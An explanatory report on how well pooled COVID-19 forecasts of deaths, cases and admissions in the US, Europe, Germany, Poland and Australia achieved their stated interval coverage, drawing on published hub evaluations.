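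The principle is still a reasonable defence of what the COVID-19 hubs did. Teams forecasting deaths two weeks ahead were estimating one distribution from nearly the same data, and much of their disagreement was noise or error. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that a simple linear pool tends to give intervals that are too wide for such short-term forecasts. For projections many months ahead, where the models differ about the course of the epidemic and are more often overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best.

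Howerton and colleagues warn that using a linear pool for models that differ only by noise exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may prompt more drastic measures than necessary, while quantile averaging models that describe truly different futures can leave a health service unprepared. They advise planners to check whether their decision would change under several pooling rules. If it would not, the choice of rule matters less.

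## Did pooled forecasts of US deaths achieve nominal coverage?

Pooled forecasts came close to nominal coverage on average. The 95% intervals of the US hub's pooled forecast for weekly deaths in the states contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Cramer and colleagues reported these figures in a comparison with 27 other models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Those weeks included the end of the first wave, the summer wave of 2020, the large winter wave and the Delta wave.

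The evaluation included models whose teams had submitted complete forecasts one to four weeks ahead for at least 25 places in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. Twenty-eight models qualified, including the pooled forecast and the baseline. The archive held four models of weekly deaths at the start and about 41 a week in 2021. The evaluators compared the forecasts with the Johns Hopkins counts as they stood on November 16, 2021, and left out 11 negative weekly counts.

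The main results combine the 50 states and all four horizons. Cramer and colleagues excluded the national forecast because its large scores would dominate the average, and the territories because their low counts are easy to predict. The 90% figure therefore applies only to the state intervals, and the national interval at the top of CDC's weekly summary could have done better or worse.

The pooled forecast's figures also come from a slightly shorter record than the baseline's, with 14,260 forecasts against 15,460, because the hub first pooled forecasts of weekly deaths in early June 2020, after much of the spring wave had passed. The difference of 1,200 equals six weeks of forecasts for 50 states at four horizons.

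With 90% coverage, the 95% intervals missed about 1,430 outcomes instead of the expected 710. States tend to miss together, which makes the coverage estimate less precise. If hits in the same week have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the five-point shortfall is more than three standard errors. Overlap between weeks and horizons makes the true standard error larger, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain, but it is probably not due to chance.

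### The pooled forecast beside individual models

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative WIS | Relative error of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub's pooled forecast | 90% | 53% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Hub's baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 34% | 11% | 1.02 | 0.85 |
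| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 | 1.21 |

Like relative WIS, the last column compares each model with the baseline, but it uses only the absolute error of the model's single best guess.

The baseline predicts only that next week will be like this week, but its coverage was almost as good as the pooled forecast's. Its intervals were wide enough to reflect most of its uncertainty. Coverage alone therefore gives little reason to prefer either forecast. The pooled forecast missed about as often but had a 39% lower WIS, so its intervals were narrower, its misses were smaller, or both.

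DeepGLEAM, from the University of California San Diego and Northeastern University, had 50% intervals that were far too wide, containing 70% of outcomes, but 95% intervals that were slightly too narrow, containing 91%. If forecasts and errors both follow normal distributions, a model whose 50% intervals contain 70% of outcomes should have 95% intervals that contain more than 99%. DeepGLEAM's errors were therefore usually small compared with its stated uncertainty but occasionally very large.

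The pooled forecast had a milder form of the same fault. Its 50% intervals contained 53% of outcomes, so on the same assumption its 95% intervals should have contained about 96%, but they contained 90%. Widening every interval by the same proportion would therefore have been a poor remedy, because the 50% intervals were already wide enough.

Most of the other models were overconfident. None of the 28 had 95% intervals that contained 95% of outcomes, and 24 had 50% intervals that contained less than half. The 95% intervals of UCLA-SuEIR, the University of California Los Angeles model, missed 69% of outcomes, nearly 14 times the nominal 5%. Covid19Sim-Simulator's central estimates were 15% more accurate than the baseline's, but its intervals were so narrow that its WIS was slightly worse.

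For half of the 26 models from outside the hub, the 95% intervals contained the observed deaths 77% of the time or less, and only two models did better than the pooled forecast's 90%. The median ensemble's intervals are about as wide as a typical component's, so width can't explain most of the pooled forecast's advantage. The pooled forecast also had the most accurate central estimates of all 28 models, which fits the earlier explanation that combining forecasts raises coverage by cancelling some of the errors in their centres.

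Biased forecasts, as well as narrow intervals, caused poor coverage. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) checks one-sided coverage at all 23 quantile levels for state death forecasts from 15 of the hub's teams, with records of 68 to 152 weeks. Some teams were well calibrated from the start. Others had forecasts that were consistently too low or too high, or intervals that were too narrow or too wide.

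Cramer and colleagues write that only the pooled forecast had near-nominal coverage at both the 50% and 95% levels. This result depends on their definition of near-nominal as within five percentage points. The pooled forecast only just met that cutoff at the 95% level, and MechBayes, a model from the University of Massachusetts, missed it by one point at the 50% level. MechBayes was closer to nominal than the pooled forecast at the 95% level, which matters more to a hospital preparing for a bad month. The cutoff is also much more lenient for wide intervals, since a 95% interval can miss twice as often as claimed and still meet it. Cramer and colleagues name the pooled forecast and MechBayes as the only models within five points at the 95% level, but DeepGLEAM, at 91%, was too.

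Some models did much better on relative WIS than on coverage, or the reverse. The University of Southern California's model had a relative WIS of 0.75, among the best eight, but its 95% intervals contained only 52% of outcomes. The epiforecasts-ensemble1 model had a coverage of 87%, close to the baseline's, but the worst relative WIS of any model, 3.17. A few very large errors could explain the epiforecasts-ensemble1 result.

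The pooled forecast's advantage was consistency. It was the only model that beat the baseline in every location, though by much more in New York (a relative WIS of 0.4) than in Vermont (0.9), where there were few deaths to predict. When Cramer and colleagues ranked the models by WIS for each combination of place, week and horizon, the pooled forecast was the only one in the top half more than 75% of the time, but it came first less often than any other model. Overconfident models such as Johns Hopkins's Bucky tended to finish near the top or near the bottom.

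### Coverage during waves

An average over 79 weeks includes many quiet ones. To see how the intervals did when deaths changed quickly, Cramer and colleagues examined waves in selected states, and presented four in detail:

- Louisiana in the summer of 2020;
- North Dakota in the autumn and winter of 2020–21;
- Michigan in the spring of 2021, when the Alpha variant was spreading;
- Florida in the summer of 2021, during the Delta wave.

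They chose states whose waves were unusually severe or came early, and excluded states with heavily revised counts. Each period ran from the first increase to the end of the steep decline.

In North Dakota and Florida, the pooled forecast's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95%. The forecasts ran too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. Coverage was higher in Louisiana and Michigan mainly because the intervals there were very wide.

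A planner in Michigan was therefore not much better off than one in Florida. The Michigan forecasts gave a fair indication of how uncertain the next month was, but their central estimates lagged behind the epidemic, as Florida's did.

Coverage for a single wave is a rough measure because it is calculated from a few forecasts that tend to miss together. Cramer and colleagues report that these four waves looked typical of a larger set, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

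Choosing waves in hindsight also raises the forecaster's dilemma, as Cramer and colleagues acknowledge. Their periods cover both the rise and fall of each wave, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because they still chose the waves for their severity.

The pooled forecast scored worst during the winter wave. Its worst one-week-ahead score was for the week ending January 16, 2021, when nine of 26 other models beat it, and its worst four-week-ahead score was for the week ending December 5, 2020, when 15 of the 26 beat it. A median can be worse than most of its components if many of them are wrong in the same direction. Over all 79 weeks, the models' penalties for predicting too few deaths were generally larger than those for predicting too many. That doesn't prove that most misses were underpredictions, since the penalties grow with the size of a miss and deaths can exceed a forecast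 by far more than they can fall short of it.

Even so, death forecasts did far better during waves than the case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues evaluated. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so rising cases give forecasters advance notice. Nearly all the individual death models used case counts as an input.

### Coverage by horizon

Forecast errors, as measured by relative WIS, were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead, but coverage hardly changed over those four weeks for most models. Coverage can stay the same because forecasters also widen their intervals. If the typical error and the interval width both double, the intervals contain the outcome as often as before but are half as sharp.

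The baseline, which assumes that nothing will change, lost accuracy faster than most models as forecasts reached further ahead. Its average WIS rose from 35.8 one week ahead to 70.1 four weeks ahead. Eleven models beat it at one week, with scores between 24.9 and 34.3, and 19 beat it at four weeks, with scores between 39.9 and 65.2. The baseline beat the pooled forecast in three weeks of the evaluation when forecasting one week ahead, but in none when forecasting four weeks ahead.

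In their discussion, Cramer and colleagues state that accuracy and calibration "were substantially degraded" as horizons increased. They base this on a separate analysis of individual models that made forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead, for which coverage of the 95% intervals tended to be stable or to decline. The pooled forecast stopped at four weeks, so this analysis doesn't show whether its coverage fell between the first and fourth weeks.

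Only two teams made 20-week forecasts for all 50 states. Their average WIS was 2.9 to 4 times higher at 20 weeks than at one week. Their intervals were wider and their penalties larger, and the biggest increase was in the penalty for predicting too few deaths. The teams had not allowed enough for the possibility that a declining epidemic would grow again.

Average coverage was stable from one to four weeks ahead, but during waves, low coverage and bias were more pronounced four weeks ahead than one week ahead. If a model's overall coverage stayed level while its coverage in waves fell with the horizon, its intervals must have covered more outcomes outside waves at longer horizons. A planner who relied on the average would then have been too cautious in quiet periods and too confident in the month before a surge.

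### What the evaluation leaves open

Cramer and colleagues point out that forecast errors are correlated across states, weeks and horizons, which makes it hard to compare models rigorously. Some teams also changed their models during the 79 weeks, so the results listed for one model can combine two or more methods. The requirement to forecast in 60% of the weeks excluded newer models and those that covered only a few states.

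Relative WIS and the ranking of the models hardly changed when the evaluators varied the entry rules or left out revised and outlying counts. They do not report this check for coverage, which a few weeks of misreported deaths could affect more, especially at the 95% level.

About 6% of the submissions arrived or changed more than 24 hours after the deadline. In each case, the team stated publicly that it was fixing a mistake in its code and had used only data available before the deadline. The evaluators scored the corrected versions. The hub had usually built its pooled forecast by then, perhaps from an uncorrected version, so the comparison may slightly favour the individual models.

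The results also mostly reflect one pooling rule, and the record ends before the Omicron wave. From November 15, 2021, the official death forecast was a weighted median of the ten models with the best recent scores, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The 90% coverage therefore comes almost entirely from the equally weighted median used before then.

### The first evaluation, in 2020

In an earlier preprint, from August 2020, Ray and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the hub's first pooled forecasts, which averaged the quantiles of six to 20 models with equal weights. They compared 2,512 forecasts of total deaths to date with the counts for the weeks ending May 23 to July 25, 2020, and reported that the 95% intervals contained 92–96% of outcomes.

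That range applies to rounded intervals. An average of several models' quantiles is seldom a whole number, so the evaluators rounded the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, which raised coverage.

| Weeks ahead | 95% intervals, unrounded | 95% intervals, rounded | 50% intervals, unrounded | 50% intervals, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 95.6% | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 93.2% | 50.5% | 59.9% |
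| 3 | 89.2% | 93.8% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Suppose a territory has had two deaths in total and reports no more. If one model predicts another death, the lower end of the averaged interval might be 2.1, so the outcome of 2 counts as a miss. Rounding that end down to 2 makes it a hit. Ray and colleagues give the example of 120 forecasts that rounding affected at the 95% level, 99 of which were for weeks without new deaths.

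Rounding is reasonable because deaths are whole numbers. But the improvement came mostly from places with almost no deaths, so it is little evidence that the intervals were wide enough where people were dying. Rounding also made the 50% intervals too wide, particularly one week ahead. The unrounded coverage of 87–90% is much closer to the 90% that Cramer and colleagues later found. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first used total deaths and averaged quantiles, while the second used weekly deaths and, after the first weeks, the median. Still, they provide no evidence that the intervals were better calibrated at the beginning.

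In the early forecasts, 1.4% of outcomes exceeded the 99% quantile, close to the 1% expected. Accuracy fell quickly at longer horizons, as it did in later forecasts. The average error in the national forecast of total deaths rose from 760 one week ahead to about 2,400 four weeks ahead.

The timing probably helped coverage. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* checks one-week-ahead intervals for total deaths separately in two parts of 2020, counting how often the actual total fell above or below the interval. The pooled forecast's intervals performed especially well in May and June. From August to December, which included the steep rise into winter, most models had trouble producing reliable intervals.

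## Why did pooled forecasts of US cases fall so far short?

Pooled forecasts of cases did much worse than pooled forecasts of deaths, and they did worst when the epidemic was changing fastest. Their 95% intervals contained about 90% of the outcomes in the states one week ahead, but less than 80% three and four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals for cases generally contained fewer than half of outcomes.

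The main evidence is the evaluation of 9.7 million forecasts by Lopez and colleagues, which covered 26 models from 24 teams over 73 weeks.

Most of the models were badly overconfident. The worst model's 95% intervals contained 23% of outcomes, so they missed about 15 times as often as they should have. Only LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any scale. The pooled forecast was further from nominal coverage than LNQ-ens1 at every level, so its 50% intervals contained less than 36% of outcomes, and its 80% intervals contained well under 80%.

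As a rough guide, if a forecaster's errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation is 44% larger than forecast, the 50% intervals will contain 36% of outcomes, the 80% intervals 63% and the 95% intervals 83%.

The pooled forecast was still among the best available. Only two models had better coverage at the scales they forecast, and only LNQ-ens1 and the pooled forecast did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. Seven of 22 models had a lower WIS than the baseline for the states, and 11 did for the nation.

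The table compares the pooled forecast's record for cases and deaths in the states. The 95% figures come from Reich and colleagues, who analysed the forecasts up to September 2021, before Omicron.

| Pooled forecasts for the states | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, one week ahead | 89–92% | 89–92% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, four weeks ahead | below 80% | 88% |
| Coverage of 50% intervals, all horizons | below 36% | 53% |
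| Sustained periods with 95% intervals covering less than half | Yes | No |

### Coverage by epidemic phase

To find out when the forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into the phases described earlier, using estimates of the reproduction number that another research group had published during the pandemic. The estimates sometimes fell below 1 for a week or two during a surge, so they counted weeks between two increasing periods as increasing, and weeks between two decreasing periods as decreasing. The low points between waves formed a fourth phase, the nadir.

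| Phase | Position in the wave | Usual fault of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Reproduction number above 1 | Too few cases |
| Peak | Between an increase and a decrease | Too few cases for most teams, too many for several |
| Decreasing | Reproduction number below 1 | Too many cases |
| Nadir | Between a decrease and an increase | Predicted further decline too often |

Nearly every team's 95% prediction intervals had their highest coverage in the nadirs, and coverage in the other phases was mostly below 95%. LNQ-ens1's coverage was close to 95% in all four phases.

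Waves have more cases and therefore higher WIS, so the evaluators adjusted for case numbers before comparing phases. For each model, they fitted a regression that predicted the logarithm of the WIS from the phase, the horizon and the number of reported cases, then used it to estimate the model's score in each phase at the average number of cases. By this measure, most teams' forecasts were worst in increasing phases and second worst in decreasing ones. The pooled forecast and LNQ-ens1 scored better than the baseline in all four phases, so even during a surge the pooled forecast was more informative than assuming cases would stay the same as last week, although its stated probabilities were badly wrong.

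Forecasts are grouped by the phase of the week being forecast. A four-week-ahead forecast for the second week of a surge was made before the surge began, when the team might have had no sign of it. Coverage in the increasing phase therefore reflects both failures to foresee a wave and failures to follow one already under way.

The pooled forecast missed in both directions. In November 2020, as the winter wave was building, its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes across the states and territories, even one week ahead. Forecasters could already see cases rising but underestimated how fast the rise would continue. In January 2021, the national forecasts were too high because cases fell much faster than expected, and only the one-week-ahead interval contained the reported number.

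### The withdrawal of case forecasts

The CDC began posting pooled case forecasts on August 6, 2020, and continued for more than a year after the failures of November. Before the CDC stopped, the hub did a preliminary evaluation in late August 2021, then shortened its official case forecast from four weeks to two on September 6 and to one week on September 27.

Reich and colleagues explain that they had no preset criteria for the cutoff. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast was fit to publish if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. This standard is lenient, because a forecast could miss in most states for the first three weeks of every wave and still pass. The rule does allow for a single terrible week being bad luck, since forecasts tend to miss in many states at once. Several terrible weeks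 in a row, in more than one wave, are much harder to explain as bad luck.

One-week forecasts did well in September but failed in December. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 12 28 weekly report* (2021) gave a 95% interval of 1,064,269 to 2,026,063 national cases for the week ending January 1, 2022. Teams submitted their forecasts a day into that week. By New Year's Day, the country was reporting close to 400,000 new cases a day, or about 2.7 million a week, a third more than the top of the interval.

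The CDC had by then stopped posting case forecasts. On its forecast page in January 2022, it cited their "low reliability" at all four horizons and said it would not summarize case forecasts again until it saw sustained improvement. It also warned people not to rely on any of the pooled forecasts, including those for deaths and hospital admissions, to decide whether or when a rapid change was coming. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub says it kept accepting case forecasts from teams until February 20, 2023.

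### The model that kept its coverage

LNQ-ens1 did better for a time. It combined three machine learning models, and its makers set the weights by hand each week based on how each model had done the week before. Its forecasts extended through the winter of 2020–21, so its good coverage doesn't come only from quiet months.

It is hard to draw a lesson from this success. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether it came from one of the three models, the data they used or the weighting by hand, because teams gave the hub only short descriptions of their methods. Several other models that combined forecasts did worse. LNQ-ens1 was also not tested on the Delta and Omicron waves, and it might have done worse in them because new variants made recent experience a poor guide. Its good coverage was confined to the wide intervals; its 50% intervals contained at most 36% of outcomes.

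### Did cases lack a leading indicator?

The usual explanation for why death forecasts did better is that forecasters could use case counts to anticipate deaths but had no comparable series for anticipating cases.

The scores fit this explanation. For deaths, Reich and colleagues found that the pooled forecast's advantage over the baseline grew with the horizon, from a 33% lower WIS to a 47% lower one. For cases, the advantage shrank. This would be expected if death forecasters knew something about the direction of the next month and case forecasters did not, because a forecast that correctly anticipates a change beats the baseline by more at longer horizons. Ray and colleagues likewise found that more individual models caught the periods of growth in deaths than in cases.

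Modellers looked for an earlier signal in internet searches, medical claims and online surveys. These data modestly improved case forecasts, but Reich and colleagues report that the gains were largest while cases were stable and often disappeared when cases rose quickly. Studies that added wastewater measurements had mixed results. These findings support the claim that no reliable indicator was available, but they don't establish that a reliable one would have fixed the forecasts.

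Leading indicators may also help less than one would expect. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) forecast daily hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts with and without case counts. They chose the best version of each model using forecasts up to June 2021, then tested it on the following year, which included Delta and Omicron. Adding case counts made little difference, especially less than two weeks ahead. Models that used the test date, which is closer to the date of infection than the reporting date is, did worse at longer horizons and around the Omicron peak.

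This result doesn't refute the lead-time explanation for deaths. Hospitals test patients on arrival, so some cases enter the records at the same time as the admission and give no warning of it, whereas deaths usually come weeks later. The study also used one simple family of models in two states. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute the whole difference between cases and deaths to lead time. Deaths may be easier to forecast partly because the time from infection to death varies so much between patients, which spreads out each wave and smooths the curve. Nobody has separated the two effects in the hub's data.

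### Did the models miss together?

The evidence that the models made the same mistake is more direct. At most one or two models predicted the growth at the start of each wave, and Ray and colleagues found that even the models with the best recent scores often just extended the latest trend.

If two of 30 models forecast far more cases than the rest, the pooled median rises only to about the 54th percentile of the other 28. In the case forecasts, most models were too low at the same time. This is an example of the correlated errors discussed earlier, which adding models cannot cancel.

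The few models that predicted a wave were not reliable either. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm, a model from the University of Victoria in Canada, was the only one to predict the rapid growth of Delta. It used data on which variants were circulating, and for a while it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later, it had the worst, because it predicted continued growth as the wave began to recede. Similarly, in January 2022, Johns Hopkins's Bucky model predicted the rise of Omicron but then forecast too many cases near the peak.

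The pooled forecast also seldom predicted a clear rise or fall. On December 14, 2020, the CDC's summary of the state and territory forecasts listed a likely decrease in nine places, a likely increase in seven, and a stable or uncertain trend in all the others. Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern across teams, where the most common type of forecast had a 50% interval that included the latest count.

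### Testing, behaviour and small places

Changes in behaviour are a plausible cause of the misses, but the evidence is weak. Only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Of these, only Columbia University's CU-select was among the six models that beat the baseline for both the nation and the states. Three models are too few to show whether the assumption helped, especially since the evaluators did not know in detail how each model worked.

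Changes in testing and reporting surely also made case counts harder to predict. Laboratories expanded their capacity, states altered their definitions of a case, and by the Omicron wave many people were testing at home without reporting the result. Home testing can't explain the most damaging errors, though, because forecasts at the start of the Omicron wave were below the official count, and unreported tests lower that count. It may have contributed to later forecasts being too high.

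Noise in small places can explain even less of the pooled forecast's failure. The national forecasts missed too, and the pooled forecast's relative WIS was almost the same at every scale, when it should have worsened in smaller places if noise there were the main problem. Most teams did do worse relative to the baseline in smaller counties than in larger ones or in the states, and Lopez and colleagues think chance plays a larger part there. Poisson variation alone gives a standard deviation of 20% in a county expecting 25 cases a week, but less than 0.1% for the nation in December 2021, when there were over a million cases a week.

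The data therefore support two of the explanations fairly well, that forecasters lacked an early signal and that they shared a habit of extending the trend. The two are closely related, since a forecaster who sees no sign of a turning point has little to go on except the trend. The effects of behaviour and testing remain conjecture.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

Ray and colleagues checked one-sided coverage for state forecasts up to March 2022 and found that the case forecasts tended to be too low, so outcomes exceeded the upper quantiles more often than they should have. The death forecasts were fairly well centred but their intervals were too narrow, so the term "overconfident" fits them better than it fits the case forecasts.

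One-sided coverage counts misses regardless of size, so a few very large errors during Omicron could not have produced this result alone. The quantiles were too low across many forecasts. Raising them all would have improved average coverage but worsened the forecasts of January 2021, when cases were falling and the intervals were already too high. The right correction depended on the phase of the epidemic, which forecasters did not know.

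Lopez and colleagues note that in many of the worst periods, the pooled forecast and others got the direction right, predicting a possible or probable increase or decrease, but at too slow a rate. If cases rise by 40% a week, a forecast of 10% a week will be far too low after a month.

A forecaster who doesn't know the future growth rate can still be calibrated by giving an interval wide enough to cover all the likely rates. Suppose a state reported 10,000 cases last week, and cases could double or halve in four weeks. A 95% interval that allows for both must run from about 5,000 to 20,000, while one that allows only for modest change might run from 7,000 to 14,000. The wide interval is of very little use to a health department because it includes both a serious wave and the end of one.

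The wide interval has an interval score of 15,000 whenever it contains the outcome. The narrow one scores 7,000 when it contains the outcome, and 40 × 6,000 = 240,000 more when cases double. The wide interval therefore has the better average if cases double in more than one forecast out of 30, which is two or three of the 73 weeks in the evaluation. National cases at least doubled within four weeks in the autumn of 2020, the summer of 2021 and December 2021, and each time the growth affected forecasts made on several Mondays.

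So the teams could have known from experience that such rapid growth was too common to leave outside a 95% interval, even if they couldn't tell when it would come. The baseline's record also suggests that the teams' intervals were too narrow. The baseline always predicts a flat trend, which is wrong when cases are growing or declining, yet it beat most teams in those phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals.

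## Did the pattern hold for hospital admissions and in other countries?

The pattern mostly held. In Europe, as in the United States, pooled forecasts of deaths came close to nominal coverage up to four weeks ahead, while pooled forecasts of cases were well calibrated for about a week and overconfident after that. The evidence on hospital admissions is patchier, but two weeks ahead, their calibration looks closer to that of cases than of deaths.

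### Cases and deaths across Europe

Sherratt and colleagues evaluated the European hub's first year, from March 8, 2021 to March 7, 2022, which included the Delta wave and the first Omicron wave. Teams submitted 48 models for the 32 countries, and the evaluators compared 29 of them with the pooled forecast.

For cases, the pooled forecast's 50% intervals contained about 50% of outcomes one week ahead and its 95% intervals about 95%, but coverage at both levels fell as the horizon lengthened. For deaths, the 95% intervals contained about 95% of outcomes at every horizon. The 50% intervals contained more than 50% of outcomes one week ahead, and their coverage came closer to 50% at longer horizons.

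The European one-week result for cases is slightly better than the 89–92% in the US states, but Sherratt and colleagues removed forecasts for any week whose count later changed by more than 5%, and for the week after it. The US evaluations mostly kept such weeks. Backlogs and corrections change counts in ways that a model of the epidemic can't predict, so removing the affected weeks probably raised the European figures.

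The excess coverage of the 50% intervals for deaths may come partly from small numbers. The European hub accepted only whole numbers, and a country that reports one or two deaths a week will often land exactly on the end of an interval. Rounding had the same effect on the first US forecasts. The pooling rule may also have contributed. Until the hub switched to the median in July 2021, a few anomalous forecasts made some of its intervals extremely wide. Its one-week death forecasts would have scored 81% worse than the baseline on average if the hub had averaged quantiles all year, and 39% better than the baseline if it had used the median all year.

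For cases, the pooled forecast also lost most of its advantage over the baseline as the horizon lengthened. Its relative WIS in a typical country rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, while for deaths it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. Four weeks ahead, the case intervals were too narrow and the central estimate was not much more useful than last week's count.

Sherratt and colleagues explain the difference partly by the speed of transmission. On average, one infection leads to the next in less than a week, so most people who will test positive in four weeks have not yet caught the virus. A four-week case forecast holds only if transmission and testing stay the same. Rising vaccination also made deaths change more slowly that year, which helped models that extend the latest trend. The evaluators advised users to give death forecasts more weight than case forecasts when looking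 more than two weeks ahead.

### Germany and Poland, week by week

The hub for Germany and Poland covered far fewer places, but its evaluation had stricter rules. The organisers registered their plan on October 8, 2020, four days before the first forecasts, and named the median ensemble as their main pooled forecast, so they could not choose the pooling rule or the score after seeing the results. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covers the ten weeks to December 19, 2020, when the second wave struck both countries. Its sequel, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covers 12 weeks of forecasts from January to March 2021, when restrictions were steadier.

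We can't learn much about coverage from either study alone because each is too short. The following record adds up the median ensemble's hits across both studies and both countries.

| Target | Weeks ahead | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 | 25 of 44 (57%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| Cases | 2 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| Deaths | 1 | 27 of 44 (61%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |
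| Deaths | 2 | 21 of 42 (50%) | 40 of 42 (95%) |

Four weeks ahead, the 95% intervals for cases contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland, or 61% overall. At that horizon, the pooled case forecast also scored worse than a model that repeated last week's count. The 95% intervals for deaths contained close to 95% of outcomes even four weeks ahead.

The 95% intervals missed the outcome in nine of the 42 two-week forecasts of cases. If the forecasts were independent, calibrated intervals would miss that often with a probability well under one in a thousand. The forecasts are not independent, because consecutive ones overlap and the second wave reached both countries in the same weeks. A handful of turning points probably produced most of the misses. Chance is still an unconvincing explanation, because coverage also declined with horizon in the European and American records.

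The choice of pooling rule made almost no difference to how many outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. Besides the median, the organisers calculated an average of the quantiles and a version weighted by recent scores. For each target and horizon in the table, the counts for the three versions differed by at most two. The median forecast sometimes had an odd shape, because it combined only about seven models. In the median forecast of Polish cases made on November 2, 2020, the 25% and 50% quantiles were almost equal, so the forecast put a quarter of its probability on a tiny range. Averaging the same models gave a smoother and more plausible distribution.

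A simple time series model that the organisers ran themselves had wide intervals and a poor score but seems to have helped the pool. Most of the submitted models were overconfident, and for almost every forecast date there were two whose 95% intervals barely overlapped. Bracher and colleagues think the time series model's wide intervals offset some of this overconfidence.

Forecasts missed in early November 2020, when Germany brought in a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules. Cases levelled off, while nearly every model predicted further growth. Later that month, total cases were flat but infections among the oldest people kept rising. Most models did not account for age and predicted too few deaths for several weeks in a row. All four misses for deaths in the table came from Germany that autumn.

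In late February 2021, the Alpha variant turned a decline in cases into a third wave. Only two of the models for Germany accounted for a second variant, and they did so from March 1, after cases had begun to rise again. In Poland, two detailed simulation models built by local teams predicted the peak in early April because the teams had anticipated tighter restrictions. The median ensemble, like most of its component models, predicted continued growth.

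Coverage rates for the 16 German states and 16 Polish provinces are less noisy because each comes from 192 forecasts, although from the same 12 weeks. One week ahead, the 95% intervals for cases contained 95% of outcomes in Germany and 97% in Poland. Two weeks ahead, they contained 90% and 83%, respectively. For deaths, coverage was between 93% and 95% in both countries at both horizons.

### Pooled forecasts by people

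One of the forecasts in the German and Polish hub came from people using their own judgement instead of a model. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) recruited 32 volunteers, about half of whom described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. Each volunteer used a web application to choose a distribution and set its median and width, and the researchers averaged the volunteers' quantiles. Taking part was tedious, and most volunteers stopped after one attempt. A typical forecast combined predictions from six people, and the only two who took part in all 21 weeks were researchers on the study.

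The pooled human forecasts of cases were severely overconfident. Two weeks ahead, their 50% intervals contained 36% of outcomes and their 90% intervals contained 55%. Four weeks ahead, the figures were 5% and 38%. The application gave each volunteer a default interval calculated from recent weekly changes, and the pooled intervals were noticeably narrower than these defaults. The volunteers also widened their intervals very little for later weeks.

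Because the hub collected these forecasts along with the others, its two evaluations allow a comparison with the median ensemble in the same weeks.

| Two weeks ahead, both countries | 95% intervals for cases | 95% intervals for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's median ensemble | 33 of 42 (79%) | 40 of 42 (95%) |
| Pooled human forecasts | 22 of 42 (52%) | 35 of 42 (83%) |

The human forecasts nevertheless scored well for cases. Bosse and colleagues compared them with a median ensemble of the hub's other models, about five on average. The ensemble had wider intervals, but the human forecasts scored better at every horizon, with an 11% lower WIS two weeks ahead. Their central estimates were closer to the outcome, and this outweighed the penalties for narrow intervals. In November 2020, the volunteers adjusted fastest when German cases stopped rising, perhaps because they had read about the partial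 lockdown, whose effect a model fitted only to case counts can't pick up until the counts change.

For deaths, the order reversed, and the human forecasts had a 26% worse WIS than the models. Forecasting deaths two weeks ahead mostly means estimating how many recent cases will end in death and when, and models do this arithmetic better than people. The models' 50% and 90% intervals for deaths also contained more than 50% and 90% of outcomes, respectively, at every horizon, so they were, if anything, too wide.

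Adding overconfident forecasts to a pool can still improve it. The hub's official ensemble included the human forecasts and one renewal model from the same researchers, which projected infections from an estimated reproduction number. Including them lowered the ensemble's WIS for cases by 10% two weeks ahead, but for deaths they helped only one week ahead. The researchers suggest widening the human intervals afterwards, because the volunteers were better at guessing the direction of the epidemic than at judging their own uncertainty.

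The forecasters were a small group, mostly based in Britain, predicting for two foreign countries. Their results support the general point that forecasts can score well despite poor coverage, but they are weak evidence about how a larger or better-trained crowd would do.

### A linear pool in Australia

Australia used a linear pool, which should give wider intervals when models disagree than the quantile pooling used by the hubs described so far. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases from July 2020 to December 2022. The government received the forecasts every week, and they covered the eight states and territories up to 28 days ahead.

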